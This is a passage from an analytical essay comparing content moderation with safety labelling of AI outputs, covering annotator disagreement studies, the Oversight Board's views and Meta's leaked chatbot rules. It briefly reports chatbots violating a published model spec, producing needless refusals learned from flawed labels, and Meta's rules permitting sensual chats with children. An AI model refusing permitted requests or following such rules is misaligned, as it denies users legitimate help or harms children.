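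OpenWeb's AI decided only whether a comment should appear before or after a professional checked it, so when it published a comment that a professional later blocked, the system was partly working as intended. Also, only one professional judged each comment, and a second might have agreed with the AI.

OpenWeb also asked 863 registered users to judge the comments. Their decisions matched the AI's 65% of the time and the professionals' 54% of the time. Barnoy warns against concluding from this that the AI was more accurate or legitimate. The AI and the users were both more permissive than the professionals, who blocked half of the comments. Users might prefer a more permissive standard, but that doesn't mean moderators who enforce a stricter one are applying it badly.

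### What happens to mistakes when one model decides

Replacing moderators with one model changes how mistakes are distributed as well as how many there are. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 10% of harmless posts, and their mistakes are independent. If every author appeals and a second moderator decides, only 1% of harmless posts stay down (0.1 × 0.1). Suppose instead that a model wrongly removes 8.7%, which is 13% fewer. If the same model also decides the appeals and repeats its answers, all 8.7% stay down, almost nine times as many as with human moderators.

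This example makes the moderators look better than they are, because they share some mistakes too, as the Knin cartoon shows. A platform can also send appeals to a person or to a different model. Meta promises a final human decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but not on most appeals over single posts. A different model would help only where it applies the policy differently, and the close agreement between Gemma and Qwen suggests that it often wouldn't.

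The same uniformity makes a misreading more damaging. If one moderator in ten misunderstands an exception for reclaimed slurs, most posts that qualify for it will stay up, but if the only model misunderstands it, they will all be removed. Meta's image bank had already repeated one reviewer's error in this way, though only on copies of a known image, while a language model can apply a mistaken reading to posts no one has seen before.

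A mistake that an AI reviewer makes consistently is easier to correct once someone finds it. The platform can change the instructions, rerun the model on past decisions and restore every post it wrongly removed. Retraining thousands of moderators takes much longer and doesn't identify the posts they misjudged. But a consistent mistake is harder to find, because disagreement between reviewers is one of the few warnings a platform gets, and a single model produces very little of it.

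Changing the model can also make decisions inconsistent. When Meta moves from Gemini to Muse Spark, the new model may classify posts that the old one allowed as violations, even though the Community Standards stay the same. To users, this would look like an unannounced rule change. Running both models on the same posts before the switch would show which decisions would change.

### The Oversight Board's position

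The Oversight Board has conditionally supported the use of language models. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (March 2026), its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less harm to the people who review disturbing material. But they warned that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and that language models might end up deciding what people can say without human rights being central to those decisions.

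They asked companies to explain how they align models with human rights standards, regularly audit the models' actual performance, and keep people involved in retraining. They also wanted independent oversight, and urged Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

The Oversight Board is preparing more detailed guidance. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026) announces a research project and invites public comments, despite the "key principles" in its subtitle. The Board wants evidence on how language models compare with people and older software, when a system should pass a post to a human reviewer, and how to test and audit the models. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which should let it examine more than the two percentages Meta has made public.

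Regular audits would address many of the problems in Meta's figures, but the auditors would need to label posts without seeing the model's answer. Some of them would also need to know the language and the region, since the employees' complaints were about nuance in languages other than English.

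## What the record predicts for safety labelling of AI outputs

In safety labelling, an annotator usually reads a prompt and a model's reply, then uses written guidelines to mark the reply as safe or unsafe or to score it. An AI reviewer can do the same work from the same guidelines.

Much of the human work of labelling AI outputs resembles large-scale content review. The Nation (2025) cites one estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. At one contractor, GlobalLogic, staff assess replies from Google's Gemini. If moderators applying the same rules disagree in predictable ways, these workers probably do too.

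### One reply and two defensible labels

Under a hypothetical guideline, annotators must mark a reply unsafe if it explains how to get past a lock. The one exception is fiction that depicts a crime, unless a reader could use the passage as instructions. A user asks for a scene in which a thief breaks into a garden shed. In the model's reply, the thief holds a small wrench in the padlock, presses lightly, and lifts the pins with a bent wire until the lock turns.

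One annotator marks the scene safe because it is fiction, a published thriller might contain the same passage, and a reader would still need the tools and a lot of practice. Another marks it unsafe because it names the tools and gives the steps in order. Both read the whole reply and remembered the exception. They disagree because the guideline doesn't specify how much detail makes a passage usable as instructions.

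Small changes to this example reproduce what happened in moderation. If the user had asked for a plain list of steps, both annotators would have marked the reply unsafe. If the guideline had said that naming a tool counts as giving instructions, they would have agreed on the scene, but both would also have rejected a harmless story that mentions a crowbar. If the user had written earlier that a neighbour was away until Sunday, an annotator who saw only the last exchange would have missed the main reason for concern. If the line about tools had appeared only in internal guidance, the public would still have thought the company allowed crime fiction, without knowing how narrow the exception had become.

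The record on moderators therefore supports four predictions about safety labels:

- Agreement will be high on plain violations and low on exceptions and implied meaning.
- Longer guidelines will reduce scatter but can spread shared errors.
- Missing context will cause disagreement.
- Unpublished guidance will come to decide what a public principle means.

### Plain violations and hard cases

In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied the same safety policy, written by the AI benchmarking industry group MLCommons, to replies from nine test sets. They agreed on every reply in two of the sets and agreed least on Puzzler, whose prompts give clues to a harmful request instead of stating it. All three gave the same label to only 64 of Puzzler's 100 replies (kappa 0.475). This fits the prediction about implied meaning, although a single set of 100 replies is limited evidence.

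High overall agreement can hide a large difference over which replies are harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an AI reviewer labelled 1,050 prompt-reply pairs. All three agreed on 90% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.72. But one person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103, so the second must have judged at least 58 of those 161 (36%) harmless. Most of the agreement was about pairs that all three considered harmless.

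Two other datasets have similar overall agreement rates. For *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests Arabic language models, two annotators agreed in 86% of 1,440 cases on whether a reply was safe. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose the action a safety system should take, such as warning the user or sending the case for review, and agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels.

Agreement appears to be lower when researchers choose borderline items. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, used a group of classifiers to find prompts with a predicted probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Annotators labelled 1,275 of them. More than one person independently judged 225 of these, with a kappa of 0.55. The annotators saw no replies, so they judged only what the user wanted.

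Clinical experts also disagree about hard cases. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in conversations about serious mental health problems, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If each reply has one right label, the experts' average error rate was at least 11.5–14.5%. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so the experts would probably agree more often about ordinary ones.

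Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. They had detailed descriptions of each point on a five-point scale and spent 90 minutes beforehand practising and discussing their differences. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters.

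The psychiatrists differed most on boundaries, meaning whether the chatbot was clear about its limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, including 96% of those that the most lenient psychiatrist scored 4. In interviews, the strictest reported giving high scores only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient accepted a reply if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

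The results on harm are harder to interpret because Jafari and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but then treat high scores on the two harm factors as signs of greater harm. The strictest psychiatrist's averages on those factors were 4.73 and 4.78. If 5 was the best score, that psychiatrist saw little danger in most replies, and the scores had little room to vary. ICC can then be low even when raters differ only slightly, just as kappa can be low when violations are rare.

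Jafari and colleagues also emphasise that disagreement was greatest on the most safety-critical replies. But the psychiatrists disagreed a lot about every type of reply, and only somewhat more about the dangerous ones. On a five-point scale, the average deviation between raters was 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. That difference is small, but unlikely to be chance. Disagreement was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations than for those about suicide.

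Experts can disagree sharply. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated simulated conversations about suicide risk. Of their 229 disagreements, the most common type (27.5%) was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Ferrao's annotators mostly differed by only one step on a four-point scale. A company that assumes all disagreement comes from borderline scores would overlook cases in which one expert endorses what another considers dangerous.

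AI reviewers also disagree on hard cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated questions that force a model to choose between two values. Three AI reviewers received OpenAI's full Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, and judged whether 5,000 replies complied. Each pair of reviewers agreed on 68–77% of the replies, and kappa for the three was 0.42.

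One reply helped a parent plan a science course that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged that the reply complied because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. As with the shed scene, both readings have some support in the text.

One reviewer being stricter overall can't explain most of these disagreements. Claude flagged 48.1% of the replies as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5%. The agreement rate implies that Claude flagged but o3 accepted about 22.5% of all replies, while o3 flagged but Claude accepted about 10%, which is hundreds of replies in each direction.

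An AI reviewer can also agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of single turns in simulated conversations. Ratings of the same turn had a correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians and 0.49 between a clinician and the AI reviewer. The higher correlation doesn't show that the AI was more accurate. If the clinicians' individual differences are independent, the average rating from a very large panel would have a correlation of about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with one clinician's ratings. The AI therefore matched a clinician's ratings better than a second clinician did, but less well than a large panel would.

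| Source | Items | Who labelled them | Guidelines or labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CourtGuard* | 850 replies from nine test sets | Three people | MLCommons safety policy | Kappa 0.48 to 1, average 0.79 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety* | 1,050 prompts with replies | Two people and an AI reviewer | Harmful or not | 90% unanimous, kappa 0.72 |
| *SalamahBench* | 1,440 replies | Two people | Safe or not | 86%, kappa 0.71 |
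| *Guarding with Judgment* | 27,819 labels on requests and answers | Two people | Action to take | 85.5% |
| Ferrao and colleagues | 225 borderline prompts | Two or more people each | Four-point harm scale, reduced to two | Kappa 0.55 |
| OpenAI | More than 1,800 difficult replies | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Desirable or not | 71–77% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5,000 replies to value conflicts | Three AI reviewers | Full OpenAI Model Spec | 68–77% by pair, kappa 0.42 |
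| *A clinically validated framework* | 488 ratings of single turns | 27 clinicians | Rating of concerning behaviour | ICC 0.31 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 replies | Three psychiatrists | Eight-factor rubric | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

The rows use different items, labels and statistics, so they aren't directly comparable, but they broadly support the prediction that people disagree more on hard cases. The best evidence is the range within *CourtGuard*, where the annotators and the policy stayed the same. Even that comparison isn't controlled, because the test sets differ in more than how openly the requests are worded.

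### Detailed guidelines and shared mistakes

None of these studies varied the length of the guidelines, so the best evidence that detail reduces disagreement is still the earlier hate speech experiment, in which detailed guidelines produced far more agreement than a short definition. The newer results show that detail alone doesn't ensure agreement. The AI reviewers had the whole Model Spec and the psychiatrists had a description of every score, yet members of each group often disagreed with one another.

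Adding detail to a rubric helps when it answers the question that raters disagree about. One more sentence in the psychiatrists' rubric, requiring a reply to state that it came from an AI, would probably have removed much of their disagreement over boundaries. But it would not have shown whether such reminders help people in distress. Every psychiatrist would have applied the strict standard, and if that standard was mistaken, all the labels would have shared the mistake.

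A leaked Meta document shows how written guidance could spread such a mistake. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries an August 2025 Reuters investigation into the document, which ran to more than 200 pages. It set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. After Reuters asked about these passages, Meta removed them and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

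The episode shows that a bad rule can pass through several layers of approval. Meta hasn't published the labels, so outsiders can't tell how many the rule affected.

Comparing different groups of annotators can reveal shared errors. Ferrao and colleagues relabelled prompts from an older dataset, WildGuardMix, and the new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of them. The differences were concentrated among prompts that disguised their purpose, and either group could have been wrong. The researchers had also selected prompts that were difficult for classifiers trained on the old labels, and some may have been difficult because those labels were wrong. The 28% mismatch therefore isn't an error rate for the whole dataset.

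In *Guarding with Judgment*, a separate AI assessment differed from the label both annotators gave in 932 cases, about 4% of those on which the annotators agreed. The researchers sent these cases to an adjudicator, along with the 4,032 on which the annotators disagreed. Without the AI assessment, they would have accepted the 932 labels with no further check.

### Missing replies and missing lives

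Annotators may lack several kinds of context, including the reply when a dataset labels only prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* reports that labels for prompts often differed from labels for the same prompts with replies. A harmful request can receive a safe refusal, so the two labels measure different things. Combining them in one dataset would produce disagreements caused by the difference in tasks rather than by the annotators.

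Earlier messages can also matter. In an account of its work on context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary talk. An annotator who sees a single exchange might approve a reply that someone with the full history would reject. Moderators had a similar problem with the Argentine poem, when they saw only one of eight images.

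Even an annotator who reads the whole conversation will lack some context. One of Jafari's psychiatrists said that rating a reply meant imagining the person receiving it, and that another rater might imagine someone different. Age, isolation and access to care can affect whether a reply helps, and a chat may reveal none of them. An AI company can't show its annotators a user's circumstances the way a platform could have shown its moderators the rest of the poem.

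The evidence supports missing context as a cause of disagreement, but it comes mostly from interviews and comparisons between tasks. A direct test would give one group of annotators a single exchange and another the full conversation, then compare agreement within each group. More context probably wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because the clinicians who split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm" were rating conversations rather than isolated replies.

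### How internal guidance decides what a principle means

Meta's chatbot rules are also the strongest evidence for the prediction about unpublished guidance. A spokesman told Reuters that Meta had clear policies against content that sexualises children. But the document for people training the models permitted something most readers of those policies would have thought was banned. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), the Reuters reporter describes the document as an operational one that employees and contractors consulted, not a loose draft.

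Some of the exceptions in the document allowed most of what the general rule banned. It banned hate speech but allowed the chatbot to demean people for their protected characteristics, including by writing an argument that one race was less intelligent than another. It let the chatbot present false information with a disclaimer. It allowed images of adults being punched or kicked but not images of death or gore. Someone who knew only that Meta restricted hate speech, falsehoods and violence could not have predicted these labels.

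OpenAI publishes more of its principles, but it also uses internal guides, called taxonomies, that describe good and bad replies. In October 2025 it updated the public Model Spec to make clear that its models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. OpenAI's automated tests scored an updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant with its taxonomies on difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable because it would keep refining its taxonomies and methods. Meta had a similar problem when it retrained its annotators and the measured prevalence of nudity rose.

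Publishing every line of guidance would not remove the need for interpretation. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three situations an annotator can face when choosing the better of two replies. The principles may favour the same reply, they may conflict, or none may favour either. In the last two situations, the annotator has to use discretion. Principles might conflict, for example, when being helpful favours advice to take an aspirin but deferring to experts favours advice to see a doctor.

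According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), research on alignment data has found that a large share of cases require this discretion, and that annotators disagree in some cases where the principles support the same answer. The paper's explanation for these disagreements is that annotators probably misread the principles or failed to apply them. In both kinds of case, the model learns from the annotators' choices, which can differ from the written principles.

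### Where the comparison with moderation breaks down

An AI company can hire specialists as annotators and give them the full conversation and as much time as they need, advantages that first-line moderators lack. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study had training, a detailed rubric and a practice session, and still disagreed. Better conditions may prevent careless mistakes, but they don't remove differences in professional judgment.

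Many annotators don't have those advantages. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union helped run the study, and dissatisfied workers may have been more willing to answer, so the percentages may not apply to all annotators. But the complaints closely match those of outsourced moderators.

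GlobalLogic contractors who review AI responses for Google had been able to skip prompts that required specialist knowledge, such as a technical question about cardiology. Google weakened this safeguard by telling them to stop skipping such prompts, according to internal messages seen by TechCrunch and described in Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. A guess from a contractor who would have skipped the question then becomes a label that looks the same as an expert's.

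A more important difference is that training combines many labels. Suppose annotators independently mislabel 20% of 1,000 safe replies of one kind. If the model learns the more common answer from the 800 correct labels and 200 wrong ones, it will treat nearly all replies of that kind correctly. In moderation, the same error rate on 1,000 acceptable posts would mean 200 wrongful removals, and the 800 correct decisions would not help the users whose posts were removed.

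But if a bad example in the guidelines leads every annotator to mark such replies as unsafe, all 1,000 labels will be wrong. The model will then learn to refuse these requests, and hiring more annotators will not help. A misreading in the training data can affect every later conversation on the subject, not just the posts in one moderator's queue. Shared errors therefore matter more in safety labelling than in moderation, and scattered errors matter less.

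The effect of annotators' individual habits depends on how items are assigned. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one of two annotators marked 56% more pairs as harmful than the other. Such differences might cancel out if a company assigned items at random to a large group of annotators. But if the stricter annotator labelled every reply on a particular subject, the model would learn that person's standard for it.

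Scattered errors also do more damage in a test than in training. If 20% of a test's labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores only 80%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores about 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The test still ranks the models correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from ten points to six.

Safety labelling also has no equivalent of an appeal. A user whose post is removed can appeal, which sometimes exposes a mistake, as it did with the Colombian police cartoon. Nobody outside the company sees most labels, and a user who receives a needless refusal can't tell that a label caused it, so the company has to look for errors itself.

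An AI company is responsible for its chatbot's replies in a way that a platform isn't responsible for its users' posts. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek told Reuters that producing troubling material differs morally and technically from letting a user post it, although the law remains unsettled. Meta's document made this distinction in places, barring the chatbot from making some sexualised images of celebrities that Horwitz thought users could probably post. Rules that work for moderation may therefore be wrong for chatbots, even if annotators apply them perfectly.

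### What could make labels more reliable

Recording annotators' reasons would address a weakness that the Oversight Board found at Meta, where nobody could explain the removals of the post about Arabic slurs. If two annotators gave the shed scene opposite labels, a sentence from each explaining why would show that they disagreed about what it means to use a story as instructions, which the labels alone would not show.

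Reasons can also help train the model. Ferrao's annotators wrote one sentence describing what each user wanted. Classifiers trained to state that intent before choosing a label did clearly better than classifiers trained on labels alone. This doesn't show that writing reasons makes annotators more accurate or consistent. Writing reasons also takes time, which many contractors say they lack, so a company might ask for them only when two annotators disagree on an item.

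Annotators should record their reasons before they see anyone else's answer. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on conversations about adolescents' mental health, clinicians first noted which criteria applied, how the chatbot had handled them and which messages were relevant. They then saw the AI reviewer's result and said whether they agreed. A clinician who saw the result first might accept a plausible answer that they would not have chosen independently.

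Worked precedents, which are past cases with an explained decision, can settle what a vague term means. Research teams often create them through calibration, in which annotators label the same practice items and discuss their differences. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts did this with 50 samples until they agreed on all the ambiguous ones. The paper reports a kappa of 0.74 on items with a three-way split in the initial votes. Since no two initial votes on any of these items matched, the figure must come from a later round or from different voters.

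Two calibration sessions helped the *SAFE-Teen* clinicians apply their rubric, but they still found it hard to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety. Jafari's psychiatrists remained far apart after one session. None of these studies had a comparison group without calibration, so the size of its effect is unknown. Precedents also carry a risk, because annotators will copy a bad example as faithfully as a good one. Meta's chatbot document contained many worked examples, including the ones Meta later withdrew. People who did not write the examples should check them before annotators use them.

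Double labelling with a tiebreaker corrects many errors that only one labeller makes, but none that both make. The procedure in *Guarding with Judgment* is better because it also sends an item to an adjudicator when the two people agree but an AI assessment differs. It will still miss mistakes that the AI also makes. A company that can't afford two labels for every item could double-label a random sample, which would at least show where its guidelines are failing.

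The *Venire* experiment showed that escalation works poorly if it depends on annotators noticing that a case is hard. Disagreement between two independent labels is a better trigger. Jafari and colleagues recommend that disagreement lead to human review or more cautious behaviour by the model. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the guideline. If a company sends every disputed reply to the same psychiatrist, the labels will become consistent only because they follow that psychiatrist's standard.

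An "unclear" label would let annotators avoid guessing, but it probably won't increase agreement. In *SalamahBench*, agreement on whether replies were safe was 86% with two classes and 78% with three, though some fall is normal when people have more options. The benefit also depends on how the company uses the label. Ferrao's four-point scale allowed annotators to choose "uncertain safe" or "uncertain harmful", but the researchers merged these with the certain answers before training. Zhang and colleagues usually counted "ambiguous" replies with those that broke the rules. Either choice may suit a particular study, but a company that did the same would lose track of which replies were unclear.

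### Which disagreements to keep

Jafari and colleagues argue that companies should preserve experts' disagreements because averaging can produce a standard that no expert holds. If one psychiatrist rates a reply 4 for boundaries and another rates it 2, the average of 3 reflects neither view. A single pass rate would also depend mostly on whose ratings the company used. If a score of 3 counted as a pass, nearly all of the 360 replies would pass by the most lenient psychiatrist's ratings, but at most 8% would pass by the strictest one's.

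This argument is convincing for disputes about what a chatbot ought to do, but it doesn't apply to every disagreement. An annotator who missed a sentence or forgot an exception has made a mistake, and the company should correct it. Disagreement over an undefined term is useful until the policy team defines the term. There is a good case for keeping several labels permanently only when informed people still disagree after reading the same material under a clear guideline. The most practical way to tell these situations apart is to record annotators' reasons for their labels.

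Disagreement can also reveal faults in the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues compared questions on which OpenAI's models gave similar replies with questions on which they differed widely. By a majority vote of the AI reviewers, all five models violated the Model Spec on 0.7% of the low-disagreement questions and 9.7% of the high-disagreement ones. The examples the researchers examined included principles that conflicted or could support opposite readings. The AI reviewers also disagreed with each other, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a policy team could use the same method to find passages that need rewriting.

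A company still has to choose how its model will behave, since the model can't give a user every expert's preferred reply. A service for people in crisis might adopt the stricter standard for boundaries, while a general chatbot has to serve users whose circumstances are unknown. If the company keeps the original labels after choosing, it could report how often the model passes under each standard. It could also retrain the model without collecting new labels if the chosen standard turns out to be wrong.
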